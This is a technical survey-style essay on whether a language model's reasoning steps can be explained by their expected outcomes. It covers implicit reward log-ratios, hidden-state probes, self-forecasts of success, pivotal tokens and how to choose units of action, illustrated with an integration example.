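We need evidence other than a process reward model's scores to claim that a language model took a step because it would raise the chance of success. A language model generating text on its own doesn't use the process reward model, and the step "Let u = x²" would get the same score even if the model wrote it only because textbooks often do. If the scores were used as rewards in training, they can at most help explain how the model acquired the habit of writing such steps, as a critic's scores can.

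When a search program uses the scores to choose a step, they explain its choice. Setlur and colleagues' search program keeps the highest-scoring of several proposed steps, so we could truthfully tell the student that it kept substitution because substitution scored higher than integration by parts. We still couldn't say why the language model proposed substitution.

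## Does the model itself carry an estimate of how things will turn out?

Even perfectly accurate scores from a critic or a process reward model wouldn't show that the language model itself expected anything when it wrote "Let u = x²." Researchers have therefore looked for an estimate in the language model's own token probabilities, its activations, and its answers when asked how likely it is to succeed.

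Their results bear on three separate claims: that the model contains information about how its response will turn out, that it uses this information to choose what to write, and that the information specifies an outcome, such as sin 4 or sin 2, and not just a chance of success. The first can be true without the others, just as a car's exhaust contains information about the state of its engine that the car doesn't use to steer.

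### Reading values from token probabilities

Rafailov and colleagues start from training with a drift penalty of strength β. They show that if training finds the best possible policy π*, then for every token a after every prefix s:

β log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

Here π_ref is the starting model, r is the reward for that token, s′ is the prefix with the token added, and V* is the value under the best policy, with the drift penalty subtracted. If the reward arrives only at the end, r is zero for every earlier token, so the left-hand side, called the *log-ratio*, equals the change in value. Anyone with both models could calculate this change from two probabilities, without a critic.

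The identity follows from the form of the best policy, which gives each token a probability proportional to π_ref × e^((r + V*(s′))/β). We divide these values by their sum, e^(V*(s)/β), so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the equation above.

Take the integral of 2x·cos(x²) again, and suppose that substitution always leads to a correct answer, integration by parts never does, and β is 0.5. If the starting model uses each method half the time, the best policy gives them weights of 0.5 × e^(1/0.5) = 3.69 and 0.5 × e^0 = 0.50, which normalize to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The value of the prompt is 0.5 × log(3.69 + 0.50), or 0.72. This is lower than the 0.88 chance of success because the drift penalty subtracts 0.16.

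The table also shows what happens if the starting model chooses substitution only 5% of the time:

| First move | Starting probability | Trained probability | β × log-ratio | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 0.50 | 0.88 | +0.28 | 1 − 0.72 |
| Integration by parts | 0.50 | 0.12 | −0.72 | 0 − 0.72 |
| Substitution | 0.05 | 0.28 | +0.86 | 1 − 0.14 |
| Integration by parts | 0.95 | 0.72 | −0.14 | 0 − 0.14 |

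In the second case, the trained model still gives integration by parts the higher probability, because the starting model favored it so strongly. But in both cases the two scores differ by exactly 1, the true difference between the two futures. A high probability for "let u = x²" may just reflect how often textbooks begin that way. The log-ratio avoids this problem by removing the starting model's influence.

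### Why the identity proves little by itself

Rafailov and colleagues also show that any language model, even one with random weights, is the best policy for some reward. Log-ratios calculated for a random model would therefore be changes in value under a reward that nobody chose. The log-ratios measure expected correctness only if training for correctness has reached its optimum.

Real training stops short of that. Suppose the developers in the first case stopped when the probability of substitution had risen from 0.50 to 0.70. The scores would be +0.17 and −0.26, a difference of 0.42, although the true difference is still 1. Before training, every log-ratio is zero, even though substitution is already the better method. A small score can therefore mean that a step hardly helps or that training hardly changed the step's probability.

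Many recipes for reasoning models have also dropped the drift penalty. The objective then has no β to set the scale and no term that ties the trained model's probabilities to those of the starting model.

Even at the optimum, the log-ratio can't separate a reward for the token itself from better prospects later. If developers added 0.3 to the reward when the model chose substitution and subtracted it again at the end of the response, the best policy and every log-ratio would stay the same. The ambiguity disappears if we know that the only reward came at the end.

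### Do these scores work in practice?

Developers already use log-ratios to score responses, and models used this way are called *implicit reward models*. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit reward models with ordinary ones, which add a layer that outputs a score. They trained both kinds from the same six small language models on the same data. The implicit models were usually worse at ranking responses that had been paraphrased or translated, though they did as well or better when the subject changed from general conversation to maths or code.

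A log-ratio depends heavily on the exact tokens. Training that raises the score of one response may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. "Let u = x²" and "Substitute u for x²" could therefore get different scores, even though they lead to the same solution.

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a model to prefer valid round trips through a network of points, visiting each point once, over invalid ones. Its log-ratio was higher for the valid trip in 99.3% of new pairs, but the model never produced a valid trip itself. A model's probabilities can therefore contain information about which answers are right even when the model can't use it to write one.

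An *implicit process reward model* applies the same idea to steps. Developers train the sum of the log-ratios over a whole solution to predict whether the answer is correct, then use the individual log-ratios to score tokens or steps. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that this training constrains the sum but not how it is divided. If the total for a three-step solution should be 3, scores of 5, −3 and 1 fit just as well as 1, 1 and 1.

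Gao and colleagues instead train the score at every prefix to predict the final outcome. This raised the ProcessBench score for finding the first wrong step from 25.4 to 39.1 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 42.2 to 45.6 for one with 8 billion. It helped less with picking the best complete response, where average accuracy rose from 25.1% to 28.1% for the smaller model and from 46.7% to 46.8% for the larger one. The original method's main weakness was in scoring steps, and an explanation needs those step scores.

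Scores for single tokens are noisier still. In *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a maths tutor and found that words such as "with" and "please" scored high at some points in training but not at others. When they added up the scores for each conversational turn, the ranking of the turns settled much sooner.

In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) found that the scores vary most where the starting model is uncertain about the next token. This makes sense because raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.02 changes its logarithm by 0.69, while going from 0.90 to 0.91 changes it by only 0.01. They argue that much of the noise occurs early in training, since the ranking of tokens gradually stabilises.

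Most of these studies trained a model specifically to score text. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, ran a test closer to our question. At each paragraph of a maths solution, they sampled four continuations and kept the one with the highest log-ratio between the trained model and its base model. Averaged over three models, this solved 63.5% of problems, while choosing among the four at random solved 66.1%. If the log-ratio measured progress towards a correct answer, choosing by it should have beaten choosing at random.

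### Can we read an estimate from the network's activity?

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict something from these numbers while leaving the language model unchanged. If a probe can predict success, the hidden states contain information about success.

Researchers usually evaluate such probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

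Xu and colleagues trained a probe to predict value from a single layer. Training moved the probe's prediction at each token towards its prediction at the next token, and its prediction at the end of the response towards the actual reward of 1 or 0. They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those with the smallest weights, and found that less than 1% of the inputs were enough to predict success about as well as the full set. They call these inputs *value neurons*, after brain cells that represent how valuable something is.

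On the prompt alone, before the model had written anything, the probe's average AUROC was 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for one model it did better than the probe on both benchmarks. The probe may therefore be detecting mostly how hard a problem looks. By the end of the response, its AUROC was mostly above 0.8, although by then the model had already written its answer.

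*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* uses a similar probe in reinforcement learning. It fits a linear model to predict the expected reward from the hidden states for the prompt and the reasoning, together with a measure of how uncertain the language model was about its tokens. The prediction serves as the baseline, in place of a critic or a group average.

A baseline that depends on the response it is applied to can bias training. The method therefore samples two responses to each prompt and uses the hidden states from each to predict the baseline for the other. On maths problems, this scored 50.1%, compared with 40.7% when each response's baseline was predicted from its own hidden states and 49.3% for PPO with a full critic. On a broader set of 17 benchmarks, it beat a strong variant of GRPO by 1.4 and 2.0 percentage points on the two models tested.

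This is good evidence that hidden states contain useful information about value. But the probe learns to predict the average success rate for the prompt, even when it reads a full response. So the probe could show that the model usually solves the student's integral, but not whether using substitution made success more likely. The paper leaves estimates for individual tokens to future work.

### Does the information go beyond difficulty?

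Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem can separate a forecast from a measure of difficulty. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes on nine models and made this comparison in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. On a model with 3 billion parameters, their probe predicted whether a finished solution was correct with an AUROC of 0.95. When the model attempted the same problem several times, the probe's error score averaged 0.48 for wrong attempts and 0.28 for correct ones.

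The result was weaker for the model most relevant here, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the output of one trained by reinforcement learning. The probe had an AUROC of 0.85 overall, but it couldn't reliably distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same problem. Only 14 problems had attempts of both kinds, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Yuan and colleagues also found that the probe predicted success from the first step with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used only the words in that step. They conclude that the model internally detects errors that don't show in its text. However, their classifier relied on word frequencies, which are a crude way to judge a line of mathematics, and a better analysis of the text might predict success more accurately.

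Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used a stronger comparison in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. Their text classifier used eleven features, such as how often the model checks or reverses its work and how long its sentences are. It predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.78 for two Qwen3 reasoning models, while the probe reached 0.81. That improvement was smaller than the 0.05 margin the researchers had set in advance.

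They then tested whether probes could identify the step where a solution went wrong. They sampled continuations along each failed solution and looked for the point after which the chance of success stayed at or below 10%. This point tends to come late, so they compared the probes with a rule that always picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through.

In ten runs with the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to find this step never beat the rule. Averaging several such probes beat it under one of two training set-ups. Another probe, which they trained to predict the success rate at each step, had a larger average error than always predicting zero. (Zero is a better guess than it sounds, because success rates in failed solutions are often low.)

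A probe's output also depends on how researchers train it. Subhnil and colleagues compared failures caused by one fatal step with near misses, in which the model could still have recovered at every point they checked. A probe trained on final answers gave the fatal-step failure the higher chance of being correct 76% of the time, while a probe trained on success rates did so only 40% of the time from the same hidden states. Explanations based on the two probes could therefore rank the same failures in opposite orders.

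Xu and colleagues report better results for individual steps. They trained another probe to predict how much each paragraph changes the chance of success, and again found that a small share of the inputs was enough. They call these inputs *dopamine neurons*, after brain cells that respond when a reward is larger or smaller than expected. When they used this probe to choose among four candidate paragraphs, the model solved 72.3% of problems, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random.

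These results do not necessarily conflict. Xu and colleagues trained and tested their probe on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3, which are the easiest to detect. Subhnil and colleagues had to find one step in a long solution, and estimated success rates from only 4 to 16 continuations. They suspect that noise in those estimates limited their probes' performance.

The evidence that hidden states contain information about success is therefore good for whole problems, even before the model starts writing, but much weaker for individual steps, especially those with a small effect.

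### Does the model use this information?

A probe can read information that the language model never uses. To find out whether the model depends on it, researchers have to change the hidden states and check whether the model's behavior changes.

Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero in a Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning. They compared this with removing the same share of neurons at random, removing neurons that help a probe predict the next token, and removing those that a standard pruning method called Wanda ranks as most important. The table shows accuracy on the MATH500 maths benchmark, where the intact model scored 75.2%:

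| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Next-token neurons removed | Wanda's choice removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

Removing the value neurons in layer 2 also cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 93.0% to 52.8%. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than 4 points, so the damage was concentrated in reasoning.

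Xu and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary and name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different responses might select different neurons, and the selected neurons might overlap with those that have unusually large activations. The second confound could explain much of the result, because deleting very large activations may disrupt the rest of the network whatever they represent.

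The model's performance may also depend on these neurons even if it doesn't use them as a forecast. A model that can no longer do algebra will fail at maths, whether or not it ever compared expected outcomes. If the model chose substitution because it expected success, lowering only its estimate for substitution should make it choose another method while leaving its algebra intact, but the deletion test doesn't check this.

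Yuan and colleagues tried gentler changes, with little success. They subtracted the direction in the hidden states that their probe associated with error, which raised accuracy by at most 4 points and lowered it by 6 at the strongest setting on the smaller model. Asking the model to revise its solution whenever the probe predicted an error didn't help either. When they mixed the hidden states equally with those from a correct solution, the smaller model's accuracy fell to zero. They conclude that the signal reflects the quality of the reasoning but doesn't control it.

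That conclusion is stronger than the experiments justify. Hidden states from another solution contain far more than an estimate of success, so mixing them in could scramble the text for many reasons. A model could also use a forecast of success without becoming more accurate when researchers alter that forecast, because removing a prediction of failure doesn't supply the right method. The experiments show that these changes don't repair bad reasoning, but not whether an estimate of success influences which step the model takes.

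The training method in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* doesn't settle this either, because the training algorithm, rather than the language model as it writes, uses the probe's prediction. No experiment described here shows that a language model chose one step over another because it expected a better result.

### What happens when we ask the model?

A simpler approach is to ask the model how likely it is to succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) did this for 1,140 Python tasks before the models attempted them. It reports that every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they wouldn't.

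In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to forecast their success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but achieved 22%. Forecasts made before the task tended to distinguish successes from failures better than those made in an ordinary review of the finished work, although the difference wasn't always significant. Agents gave the most realistic probabilities when asked to look for bugs.

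The problem hasn't gone away in more recent models. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on tasks that involve running commands on a computer, using only the task description. The table shows by how many percentage points the average forecast exceeded the actual success rate:

| Model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 22 | 24 |
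| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 |

All the models lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark, but by less than their performance fell. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) likewise found that a model's rating of its own skill, based on a task description, did not reliably predict how well it did.

A contrastive explanation depends on the order of the forecasts, so it can still work when the model is overconfident. Suppose a model predicts a 90% chance of success on tasks that it solves 60% of the time, and 70% on tasks that it solves 20% of the time. Both forecasts are far too high, but they rank the tasks correctly. But these studies compare different tasks. To explain why the model chose substitution, we would need forecasts that correctly rank two possible steps in the same task.

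*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) comes closer by having an agent state its confidence with every action. The paper defines the correct confidence as the probability of eventual success given everything so far, which is the value of the prefix when the reward is 1 or 0. It rejects asking whether the current step is correct, because a long task can have many valid next steps.

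Forecasts like these have an advantage over a probe's predictions because they become part of the prefix. Once the agent writes "30% confident", those words can affect what it does next. Researchers could test this by changing the number to 90% and seeing whether the agent still changes its approach.

A model's stated forecasts seem to convey less than a probe can find in its hidden states. Xu and colleagues asked models to state their confidence before answering. These statements had an average AUROC of 0.52, compared with 0.67 for value neurons, although both methods scored 0.69 for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500. Yuan and colleagues found that stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

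### Which outcome does the model expect?

Every estimate so far has been a single number about success, so the problem of value ambiguity remains. Even a perfect estimate couldn't show that "Let u = x²" risks the wrong answer sin 2 for the definite integral, while the power series risks no answer.

Researchers can also train probes to predict other outcomes. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) trained probes to estimate how far a model was through its reasoning. The probes sorted tokens into ten equal stages and were correct about 27% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Accuracy fell on solutions longer than any in the training data.

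Such a probe might distinguish a step that leads to a quick answer from one that leads to pages of algebra. But Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues warn that it may partly be detecting how many tokens the model has already written, which would be little help in predicting what is still to come. They also trained models to write their own progress estimates, and the best model's estimates were off by 16 percentage points on average on maths problems.

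They cite other research in which probes recovered a model's final answer before the model wrote it. This is the most promising result for our purposes, because a probe that predicts answers could give separate probabilities for sin 4, sin 2 and no answer. But the probe would have to detect the risk at "Let u = x²", before the text contains the mistake, because once the model has written "the integral of cos u from 0 to 2", a human reader could also predict sin 2.

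A model can also describe an expected outcome in words. If the student asks what the substitution is for, the model can reply that it turns the problem into the integral of cos u, which is more informative than a score. But the forecasting studies above asked for probabilities and didn't test such descriptions. Asking also creates a new prefix, and the model could answer the question well from its general knowledge of calculus, whatever led it to write the step. A model that always gave "sin 4" as the expected answer to the definite integral after "Let u = x²" would sound sensible but mispredict 30% of its own continuations.

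## What should count as one action?

In the examples so far, we have treated "Let u = x²" as one action, although the model writes it as several tokens. To explain an action by its expected outcome, we need to know where the action begins and ends, and what the model could have done instead. A single token is usually a poor unit for explaining a choice, even though researchers most often count each token as an action.

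### Why a token is an awkward unit

Suppose a student watches the model integrate 2x·cos(x²) from 0 to 2 and stops it at three points. Each time, the student asks why the model wrote this token and not that one (the numbers are invented):

| Text so far | Token written | Alternative | Chance of success after each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | "Let" (probability 0.60) | "Set" (0.35) | 0.70 and 0.70 |
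| "Let u = x" | "²" (0.995) | "³" (0.003) | 0.70 and 0.20 |
| "The integral becomes the integral of cos u from 0 to" | "2" (0.30) | "4" (0.70) | 0.06 and 0.99 |

At the first point, "Let" and "Set" lead to the same solutions, so there is no difference in outcome to report. At the second, "³" would have led to worse results, but the model was almost certain to write "²", so there was hardly a choice to explain.

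Only the third question gets a useful answer. Most continuations after "2" end with sin 2, and nearly all continuations after "4" end with sin 4. This explains why the solution failed, but not what the model was trying to achieve.

The same first token can also begin different plans. Take the original integral without limits, where substitution succeeds 90% of the time and integration by parts 10%. Suppose the model starts with "Let" half the time and "We" the other half:

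| First word | Goes on to substitution | Goes on to integration by parts | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let" | 80% | 20% | 0.74 |
| "We" | 70% | 30% | 0.66 |

The two methods differ by 0.80, but their first words differ by only 0.08, because the model can still use either method after either word. Comparing first tokens would therefore make the choice of method look much less important than it is.

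### How much can one token change?

*TPPO* gives an exact formula for the effect of a token when the reward is 1 or 0 and there is no discount. Take every continuation the model might write from a prefix, and divide them into those that succeed and those that fail. Bayes' rule then gives:

log-odds of success after token a − log-odds before it = log [P(a | success) / P(a | failure)]

Here P(a | success) is the share of successful continuations that start with the token a, and P(a | failure) is the share of failed continuations that start with it. The token multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of the first share to the second.

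A 50% chance of success means odds of 1. If a token is three times as common in successful continuations as in failed ones, seeing it raises the odds to 3, which is a 75% chance. If the ratio is 1.02, the chance rises only to about 50.5%.

In the student's third question, the chance of success before the limit was 71%. The token "2" starts about 2.5% of the successful continuations and 97% of the failed ones, so it divides the odds of success by about 38 and lowers the chance to 6%.

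A nearly forced token is common in both groups, so its ratio has to be close to 1. If the chance of success is 50% before a token with a probability of 99%, that token's ratio can be at most 1.02. A token with probability p can't change the chance of success by more than 1 − p, because the chance before the token is the average of the chances after each possible token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

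Changes in log-odds also add up, so the effect of a phrase is the sum of the effects of its tokens. Compare two ways of starting the substitution, using the chances in the previous table:

| Wording | First word | Second word | Rest | Total change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let u = x²" | +0.20 | +1.15 | 0 | +1.35 |
| "We substitute u = x²" | −0.18 | +1.53 | 0 | +1.35 |

Both phrases raise the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.90. In a token-by-token explanation, "We" would be labeled a small mistake and "Let" a small improvement, even though they begin the same decision. Totaling the change over the whole phrase avoids this problem because the result is 0.20 for both.

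### Which tokens are real choices?

Measurements confirm that most tokens are nearly forced. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on maths problems. Depending on the model, 64% to 78% of tokens had a probability of about 99% or more.

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how uncertain Qwen3-8B was about each next token, using *entropy* (−Σ p log p, summed over all possible tokens). About half of the more than one million tokens of reasoning they examined had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672, roughly the entropy of a 60–40 split between two tokens. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however" and "suppose", which often begin a new line of thought. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

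They then trained models by reinforcement learning on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on every token, this raised the average score on six maths benchmarks by 4.1 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and by 0.5 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. Training on only the other 80% worked much worse. This suggests that most of the improvement from reinforcement learning comes from training on a minority of tokens.

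Reinforcement learning mostly didn't change which positions were uncertain. When Wang and colleagues compared a trained model with the model it started from, about 87% of the positions in the most uncertain 20% were the same. Earlier training on text largely determines where a model is uncertain.

High entropy doesn't prove that the model is making an important decision. A choice between "Let" and "Set" can produce high entropy even when either word would do. *RREDCoT* (2026) calls this the trap of synonyms. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) cites other researchers' warning that most high-entropy tokens are not planning tokens.

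Other follow-ups from 2026 complicate the picture further:

- *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that token entropy mixes uncertainty about whether the solution will succeed with uncertainty about which strategy it will use. A model choosing between substitution and a power series could be very uncertain about the method even if both are equally likely to work.
- *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found that low-entropy tokens had nearly the same entropy distribution in successful and failed responses, whereas very high entropy was more common in failed ones.
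- *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) selects tokens by combining entropy with the probability of the token the model actually wrote, because putting too much weight on improbable tokens can make training unstable.
- *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) warns that training can fail through collapsing response length or unstable reasoning even when some high-entropy tokens carry a useful signal. It uses a different measure, the entropy of the model's attention to earlier text.

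A more direct approach is to look for tokens that change the chance of success. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) calls these *pivotal tokens*. Its search estimates the chance of success at both ends of a stretch of text. If the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, it splits the stretch and repeats the test on each part, down to single tokens.

Ko and colleagues instead sampled 64 continuations after every token and looked for sharp drops in the share that were correct, which they call *cliffs*. In one problem, Llama-3.1-8B had to factorise 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. It wrote a 7 where the 3 should have been, and most continuations from there were wrong. "Why 7 and not 3?" is a good question to ask about a single token, because the alternative is obvious and leads to very different results.

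They tested the cliffs by sampling new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff in each failed solution. For Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems, 60% of continuations from before the cliff succeeded, compared with 23% from after it. But a cliff was not always the mistake itself. In one solution by another model, two cliffs occurred at different places from the arithmetic error, and the chance of success recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and started correcting its work.

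Some of the cliffs are probably not real. Ko and colleagues classify 9% to 48% of them, depending on the model, as deterministic, meaning the model gave the token a probability above 99%. Such a token can't lower the true chance of success by more than 1 percentage point, but a cliff requires a measured drop of at least 18 points. The difference is probably sampling noise. If the true chance of success stayed at 50% throughout, noise alone would create a cliff at about 0.3% of tokens, or roughly one in a 300-token solution.

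This would also help explain why training models to avoid deterministic cliffs improved accuracy less than training them to avoid the other kinds. Ko and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard it is to change a choice the model is nearly certain about.

Even a probable token can affect the outcome. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found almost no correlation between a token's probability and whether the likely outcome changed at that point. This is compatible with the limit above, since a token with a probability of 0.8 can still change the chance of an outcome by up to 20 percentage points.

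### Sentences and steps

A sentence or a reasoning step is a better unit for the student's original question, because "Let u = x²" is long enough to commit the model to a method. It also takes much less compute to study. Sampling 64 continuations after every token of a 500-token solution would take about 8 million tokens, compared with about 400,000 for sampling after each of its 25 sentences.

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps still made little difference to the chance of success on a set of competition maths problems. In one solution, a single step supplied the key idea, and the model always finished correctly after it. *TPPO* gives a similar example, in which the step "Choose 2 of the remaining 4" raised the chance of success by 0.43.

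The change in the chance of success shows whether a step was better than what the model would usually have written, so even a step the solution needs can produce a change of zero. Suppose the model always writes "Then du = 2x dx" after choosing the substitution. The solution may depend on that line, but the chance of success already reflected that the model would write it, so the chance stays the same when it does.

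*Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) raises a related problem with a measurement that takes less compute, in which the model has to answer immediately after each segment. The measurement underrates segments that help only later, such as those where the model works out what the question means.

If we use steps as actions, the alternatives must also be steps. We could sample many possible next sentences and group them by method, so that "Let u = x²" and "Set u = x²" count as the same action. The group's Q-value is then the average of its sentences' Q-values, weighted by their probabilities. Grouping removes the synonyms but not the value ambiguity, and a person or another model has to decide which sentences belong together.

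### Tool calls and turns

When a model uses tools or talks to a user, it receives no new input until it finishes a tool call or a message, so each tool call or message is a reasonable candidate for a single action.

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette et al., 2024) trains models at two levels at once. An agent shopping online might write `search[queen-sized bed, black]`. At the upper level, this whole utterance is one action, and a critic estimates its Q-value. At the lower level, each token, such as "search" or "queen", is a separate action.

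Zhou and colleagues show that for any model that writes token by token, the value of the conversation so far is the same at the start of each utterance whether we count utterances or tokens as actions. To get this result, they pad every utterance to the same length L and replace the discount factor γ with γ^(1/L) per token. With 64 tokens per utterance and a discount factor of 0.95, the factor per token is about 0.9992, so 64 tokens discount a later reward as much as one utterance does.

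This equivalence doesn't divide the credit within an utterance. Suppose the search above raises the chance of buying the right item from 0.40 to 0.70. Both descriptions give these two values, but we can't tell from them whether "queen-sized" or "black" made the difference. In its basic form, ArCHer gives every token in the utterance the same advantage. An optional network estimates a baseline at each token, but its purpose is to reduce noise in training. To explain why the model included "black", we would have to estimate values inside the utterance separately.

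There are still good reasons to train at the upper level. In Zhou and colleagues' worst-case analysis, the bound on the squared error of the advantages is γ√L times larger for a token-level critic, or 7.6 times in the example above. On a game of Twenty Questions, ArCHer needed less than a hundredth of the samples that token-level PPO did. Unlike PPO, ArCHer also reuses old data, so the choice of unit may not explain the whole difference.

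Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, provide a cleaner test. They trained agents with a process reward model and varied whether it rewarded each token or each step, where a step is the agent's reasoning plus the action that follows. The table shows success rates on a shopping task and on Sokoban, the box-pushing game:

| Rewards used in training | Shopping | Sokoban |
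|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Outcome and token rewards | 82.0% | 89.1% |
| Outcome and step rewards | 89.1% | 93.0% |

Token rewards worked less well than step rewards, but better than none. Liu and colleagues suggest that very fine-grained rewards add noise, especially over long tasks. These results come from one training run each, but the same pattern appeared over three runs on the shopping task, where the step-based method averaged 86.5% and an existing token-based method averaged 81.5%.

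This shows that steps are a better unit for training these agents, but not necessarily for explaining their behavior. Such a step can contain pages of reasoning in which the agent considers and rejects several plans. If a customer asks why the agent searched for a black bed, the answer may be in just one sentence of that reasoning.

### Do different cuts give different explanations?

Researchers have no agreed way to divide a model's reasoning into steps. *TRACES* (2026) lists several methods, including splitting at every sentence or paragraph, splitting where entropy is high, and using another model to mark the steps. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes splitting at line breaks as the common default but notes that few researchers have tested it.

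Researchers often decide what counts as one action based on convenience. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) merges neighbouring steps whenever there are more than 100, to save computation. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) used a prompt with instructions to put each step on its own line, but separated the steps at blank lines. A whole solution that followed the instructions exactly could therefore count as one step. On one set of school maths problems, the study excluded 14% of a Mistral model's answers because they contained fewer than two recognisable steps.

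What counts as one action can change what an explanation picks out. Ko and colleagues tested whether they could find their cliffs with less computation by comparing the chance of success only at the ends of fixed chunks. Chunks of 4 tokens found 41% of the cliffs, and chunks of 32 found 35%. This method misses a sharp drop if the chance of success recovers within the same chunk, while several small drops can add up to a large one. Phi-4's search has the same weakness, and its report states that the search is sure to find every pivotal token only if the chance of success moves in nearly one direction. Some of the cliffs the chunks missed were probably noise, so these figures may exaggerate the problem.

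Broad patterns seem to be more stable. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) classified the mental processes in models' reasoning, such as deriving a result or organising information. Splitting 100 responses by sentence instead of paragraph raised the average number of pieces from 112 to 182, but no category's share changed by more than about 6 percentage points.

*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) measured how the effect of changing an input attribute grew as a model reasoned. It divided each response into 5, 10 or 20 equal segments. The effect grew on all three datasets whichever division was used, but the estimated rate of growth depended on the number of segments. On one dataset, the rate fell from 0.61 with 5 segments to 0.32 with 20.

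An explanation of one choice needs its own test, which could work like this:

1. Before sampling anything, choose the outcome features to compare, such as the final answer.
2. Cut the same response in several ways, for example by sentence, by paragraph and into equal chunks.
3. Under each cut, sample continuations at the boundaries and find the piece that changes the outcomes most.
4. Repeat the measurement with the same cuts and new continuations, to see how often the result changes through noise alone.
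5. Reword the response without changing its meaning, for example by replacing "Let" with "Set", and measure again.

If every cut identifies the same part of the response and the same change in outcomes, the explanation doesn't depend on an arbitrary boundary. If the cuts differ more often than the repeated measurements do, the explanation should specify which cut it uses. The log-odds identity provides a check, because it requires any two cuts with the same start and end points to give the same total change between those points, apart from sampling noise, so they can differ only in how they divide that change.

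### Matching the unit to the question

No single unit suits every question, so it makes sense to start from what the person wants to know:

| Question | Unit | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| "Where did this calculation go wrong?" | Token | The digit or symbol written, and the other likely ones |
| "Why did you use this method?" | Sentence or step | Groups of next sentences that begin each method |
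| "Why did you search for that?" | Tool call or turn | Other calls the model might have made at that point |
| "Why did you refuse?" | Whole response | Other complete responses to the same prompt |

If one action is a whole response, the model has nothing left to write after it, so the expected outcome has to be something that happens afterwards, such as the reward or the user's reply. If one action is a tool call, the expected outcome includes what the tool returns.

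For the student who asked about substitution, the action is the sentence "Let u = x²", and the alternative is the group of sentences that begin integration by parts. If the student then asks why the answer came out as sin 2, the action should instead be the single token where the model wrote 2 instead of 4.

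## Can sampled continuations show what a step is expected to lead to?

After choosing an action and an alternative, we can let the model finish the text many times from each and compare the results. The finished texts show which answer the model reached and how it got there, whereas a critic or a process reward model gives only a score.

### Comparing two sets of continuations

Suppose the model is integrating 2x·cos(x²) from 0 to 2, and we want to compare "Let u = x²" with "Expand cos(x²) as a power series". We can do this in four steps:

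1. Keep the prompt and everything the model had written before this sentence.
2. Add "Let u = x²" and sample a set of continuations. Then go back, add the power-series sentence instead and sample another set.
3. Record the same outcome features for every finished text.
4. Average each feature over each set, and subtract one set of averages from the other.

The averages might look like this (the numbers are invented):

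| Outcome feature | After "Let u = x²" | After the power-series sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the integral of cos u | 0.98 | 0.02 | +0.96 |
| Answers sin 4 (correct) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
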